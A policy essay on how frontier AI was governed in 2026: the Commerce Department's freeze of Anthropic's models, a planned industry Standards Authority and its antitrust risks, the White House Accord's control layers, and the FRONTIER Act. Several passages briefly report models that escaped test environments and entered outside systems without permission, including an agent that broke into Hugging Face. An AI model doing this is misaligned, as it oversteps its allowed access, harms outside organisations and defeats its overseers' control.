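In June, the Commerce Department froze Anthropic's models using export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The government could stop a model without any standards body, but Anthropic had no published test to pass. Neither did OpenAI when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

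In June President Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September a coalition of civil society groups was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework while writing their own guardrails. Outside scientists also cannot challenge the review criteria while they remain unpublished.

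### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) traces the idea to a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July. On 24 September *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

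The companies had wanted a federal supervisor, but the plan stalled after a draft executive order that would have helped create the supervised body did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its founders have not explained how it would enforce any of this.

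The Information's sources hoped for a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that work was under way. The Authority is best treated as a plan until the companies announce that it has opened.

FINRA depends on compulsory membership and on a supervisor, the SEC, that can rewrite its rules, and the companies cannot create either on their own. A developer could leave the Authority and keep selling a model after a verdict it disliked. The Authority would be more like UL in its early years, when UL's approval mattered because insurers asked for it. Insurers or large customers could also ask for the Authority's certificate, but they would first have to decide that it was worth something.

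The Authority's most important power may be certifying auditors. If other rules require developers to hire an outside auditor, and the Authority decides who qualifies, the companies would control the list of auditors they choose from.

### The competition-law problem

Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported.

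Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but his worry has a long history. The steel companies that packed NFPA's meeting also believed, at least in part, that the rival plastic product was dangerous. A safety test written by three companies could reflect their honest view of the risks and still be cheapest for those three to pass.

Federal supervision can also help protect a private body from competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable for making its members cut their wire connections to a Dallas broker without giving him reasons or a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court refused to apply competition law to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did have power over them. An AI body under a federal agency with real authority might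 earn similar protection, while a body with no supervisor would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*.

The companies could seek a weaker protection under the 1993 Act, which spares standards bodies triple damages. But the Act covers only bodies with features such as a balance of interests and an appeals process, and a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have difficulty qualifying. To qualify, they would have to give companies like Cohere, and people from outside the industry, a real share of the votes and a right of appeal.

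An agreement to slow down together carries more antitrust risk than an agreement on tests. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Each company can slow down by itself without legal difficulty. If the companies agreed to hold back products, a court could treat the agreement as competitors restricting supply, whatever their reasons. A privately run Authority cannot grant the antitrust protection that Hassabis's plan for a coordinated slowdown would need.

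### The White House Accord

On 29 September the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the president now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Under the Accord, each company should set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

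- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

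The wording on unintended access followed several disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The Accord has no penalties and is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is not among the three planning the Authority, called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

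The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Until they agree, the Accord sets no limit on acceptable risk for auditors to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company's staff could review one in every hundred sessions in which its AI agents work unsupervised, and another's one in every ten thousand, and both companies could receive a clean report if each followed its own policy.

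On 3 December officials met the companies again and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against.

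These dates are at least specific enough that outsiders can see if a company misses one. They could then complain publicly, and perhaps to a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission has for decades treated breaking published privacy promises as deceiving customers, and it could try the same argument against a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord but did not comply. The commission does not have to bring such a case, and a private citizen cannot force it to.

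Trump has also mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming its members or explaining how it would work. In early October he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill in Congress closest to a supervised system is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would use licensed private verifiers, an idea close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

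The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places more duties on larger developers. Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Very large developers are companies with revenues above $5 billion that, together with their affiliates, have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules.

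A developer would choose and retain its own verifier. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires it to report at least every six months. A dispute over a bad report would run to a tight timetable:

| Days after the developer receives the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
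| Up to 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the Under Secretary its response, with the verifier's opinion |

None of these steps takes a model off the market. If the verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model, including the company's internal use of it, through a provisional order of up to 45 days or a final order of up to 90. Renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day.

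The two procedures leave a gap when a verifier judges a developer's safeguards inadequate but does not think a catastrophe is imminent. The Under Secretary could write rules that make corrections compulsory in such cases, but the emergency power would not apply. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted licensed verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix inadequate safeguards earlier.

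The verifiers would have a reason to be frank, because one could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. But they would have only a handful of possible clients, which could make them reluctant to criticise any of them. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

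The benchmark that verifiers apply is more lenient than it sounds. Developers must reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring its users $20 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that caused $100 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, and on a simple calculation the model would pass. It would still pass if the chance were 19%. A verifier could give deaths more weight than this, or ask whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit, but the definition does not require it to.

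Measuring the risk is also hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Supporters see this as a reason to use private verifiers. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, praises the bill for using specialists' expertise while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria. But the department would also need experts to tell a good verifier from a bad one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the Under Secretary responsible for this work in a single line of its definitions.

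### What has happened to the bill

OpenAI supports the requirement for independent assessment but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants AI development to slow down, told CBS that the companies probably would not take strong enough measures without government involvement.

The most heated dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors argued that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that the bill would displace those laws while dropping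 the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. Employees could report incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the bill would not protect their jobs.

On 19 November Trahan changed course. Her new summary describes "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later the full text was still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

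The House sent the original bill to two committees the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if all members vote. Any law will therefore need the president's signature or many Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in several AI bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

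A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a more direct power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it.

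### State laws, Britain and Australia

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. The public can therefore compare what companies promise, but depends largely on the companies and on whistleblowers to learn whether they keep those promises.

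New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar safety frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office's officials will monitor these companies as their regular job, a role that California mostly lacks.

Illinois goes furthest on verification, requiring independent audits from 2028. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced that requirement with federal rules. Under the November version, it could survive if it counts as more protective than the federal rules. A court might have to decide that, because one law can require more frequent audits while another requires more thorough ones. The federal system might not start any sooner than the Illinois audits. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier at the end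 of that year, the companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire one.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government, employs researchers who test frontier models, often before release, and publish some of their methods and findings. It knows much more about the models than most regulators could, but it relies on developers agreeing to give it access and cannot block a release. Its work on best practice could enter formal standards through BSI, the British national standards body, although BSI has no vote on the European standards that support EU law.

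Australia plans a regulator, which could not draw on a domestic frontier developer for expertise and so would probably depend on tests done by the British institute or by the companies themselves. It could still control what firms may sell or use in Australia. Because the Australian market is modest, the power to refuse access would give the regulator some leverage over a developer, but not enough to change how the developer trains a model.

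### Fallbacks, knowledge and outside review

Events since June look a good deal like the agenda-setter model. Google and Hassabis proposed bodies under federal supervision when the freeze on Anthropic's models was still recent. By late September the draft executive order had stalled, the president was praising self-policing, and the companies were planning a body with no supervisor. The record also fits another explanation, that the companies wanted a supervisor all along but could not get the administration to provide one.

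| Arrangement | Where it stands | What applies if the companies do too little | Who has the technical knowledge | Can an outsider force a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Improvised federal orders, or nothing | The companies | The companies have announced no way to do so |
| White House Accord | Signed, with the first deadlines ahead | A possible later law | The companies and the auditors they hire | No |
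| FRONTIER Act | Unpassed bill | Emergency orders, if catastrophe is imminent | Licensed verifiers | No, though state attorneys general could sue over some breaches |
| California and New York | Law in California, from January 2027 in New York | Fines for breaking the law's duties | Mostly the companies | No, but the public can send in reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | No power to stop a release | Government researchers and the companies | No |

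For now, the United States falls back on export controls, which can stop a model quickly but bring the government into conflict with its own leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this ad hoc approach by making the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, although an order on other grounds might still be lawful.

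The companies' standards could also gain legal force without any official approving them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers' safety frameworks would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, and auditors would have to follow generally accepted ones. If the Authority is the only organisation writing such documents when the law takes effect, its standards will be the obvious choice. A company could also cite them to defend itself against a negligence claim. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit the standards' legal influence, provided that the office had staff who could write better requirements.

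Outsiders have the weakest position in every row of the table. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report a critical safety incident, but the Under Secretary "shall review" each developer's report and only "may review" one from the public. A biologist who showed that a verifier's test was too small could write to the Under Secretary, who could order a new assessment but would have no duty to. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, must give reasons when it denies a petition. A right to petition for a different test would take some of the new office's time, but it would give people who don't work for a developer or a verifier a way to make somebody explain the number.
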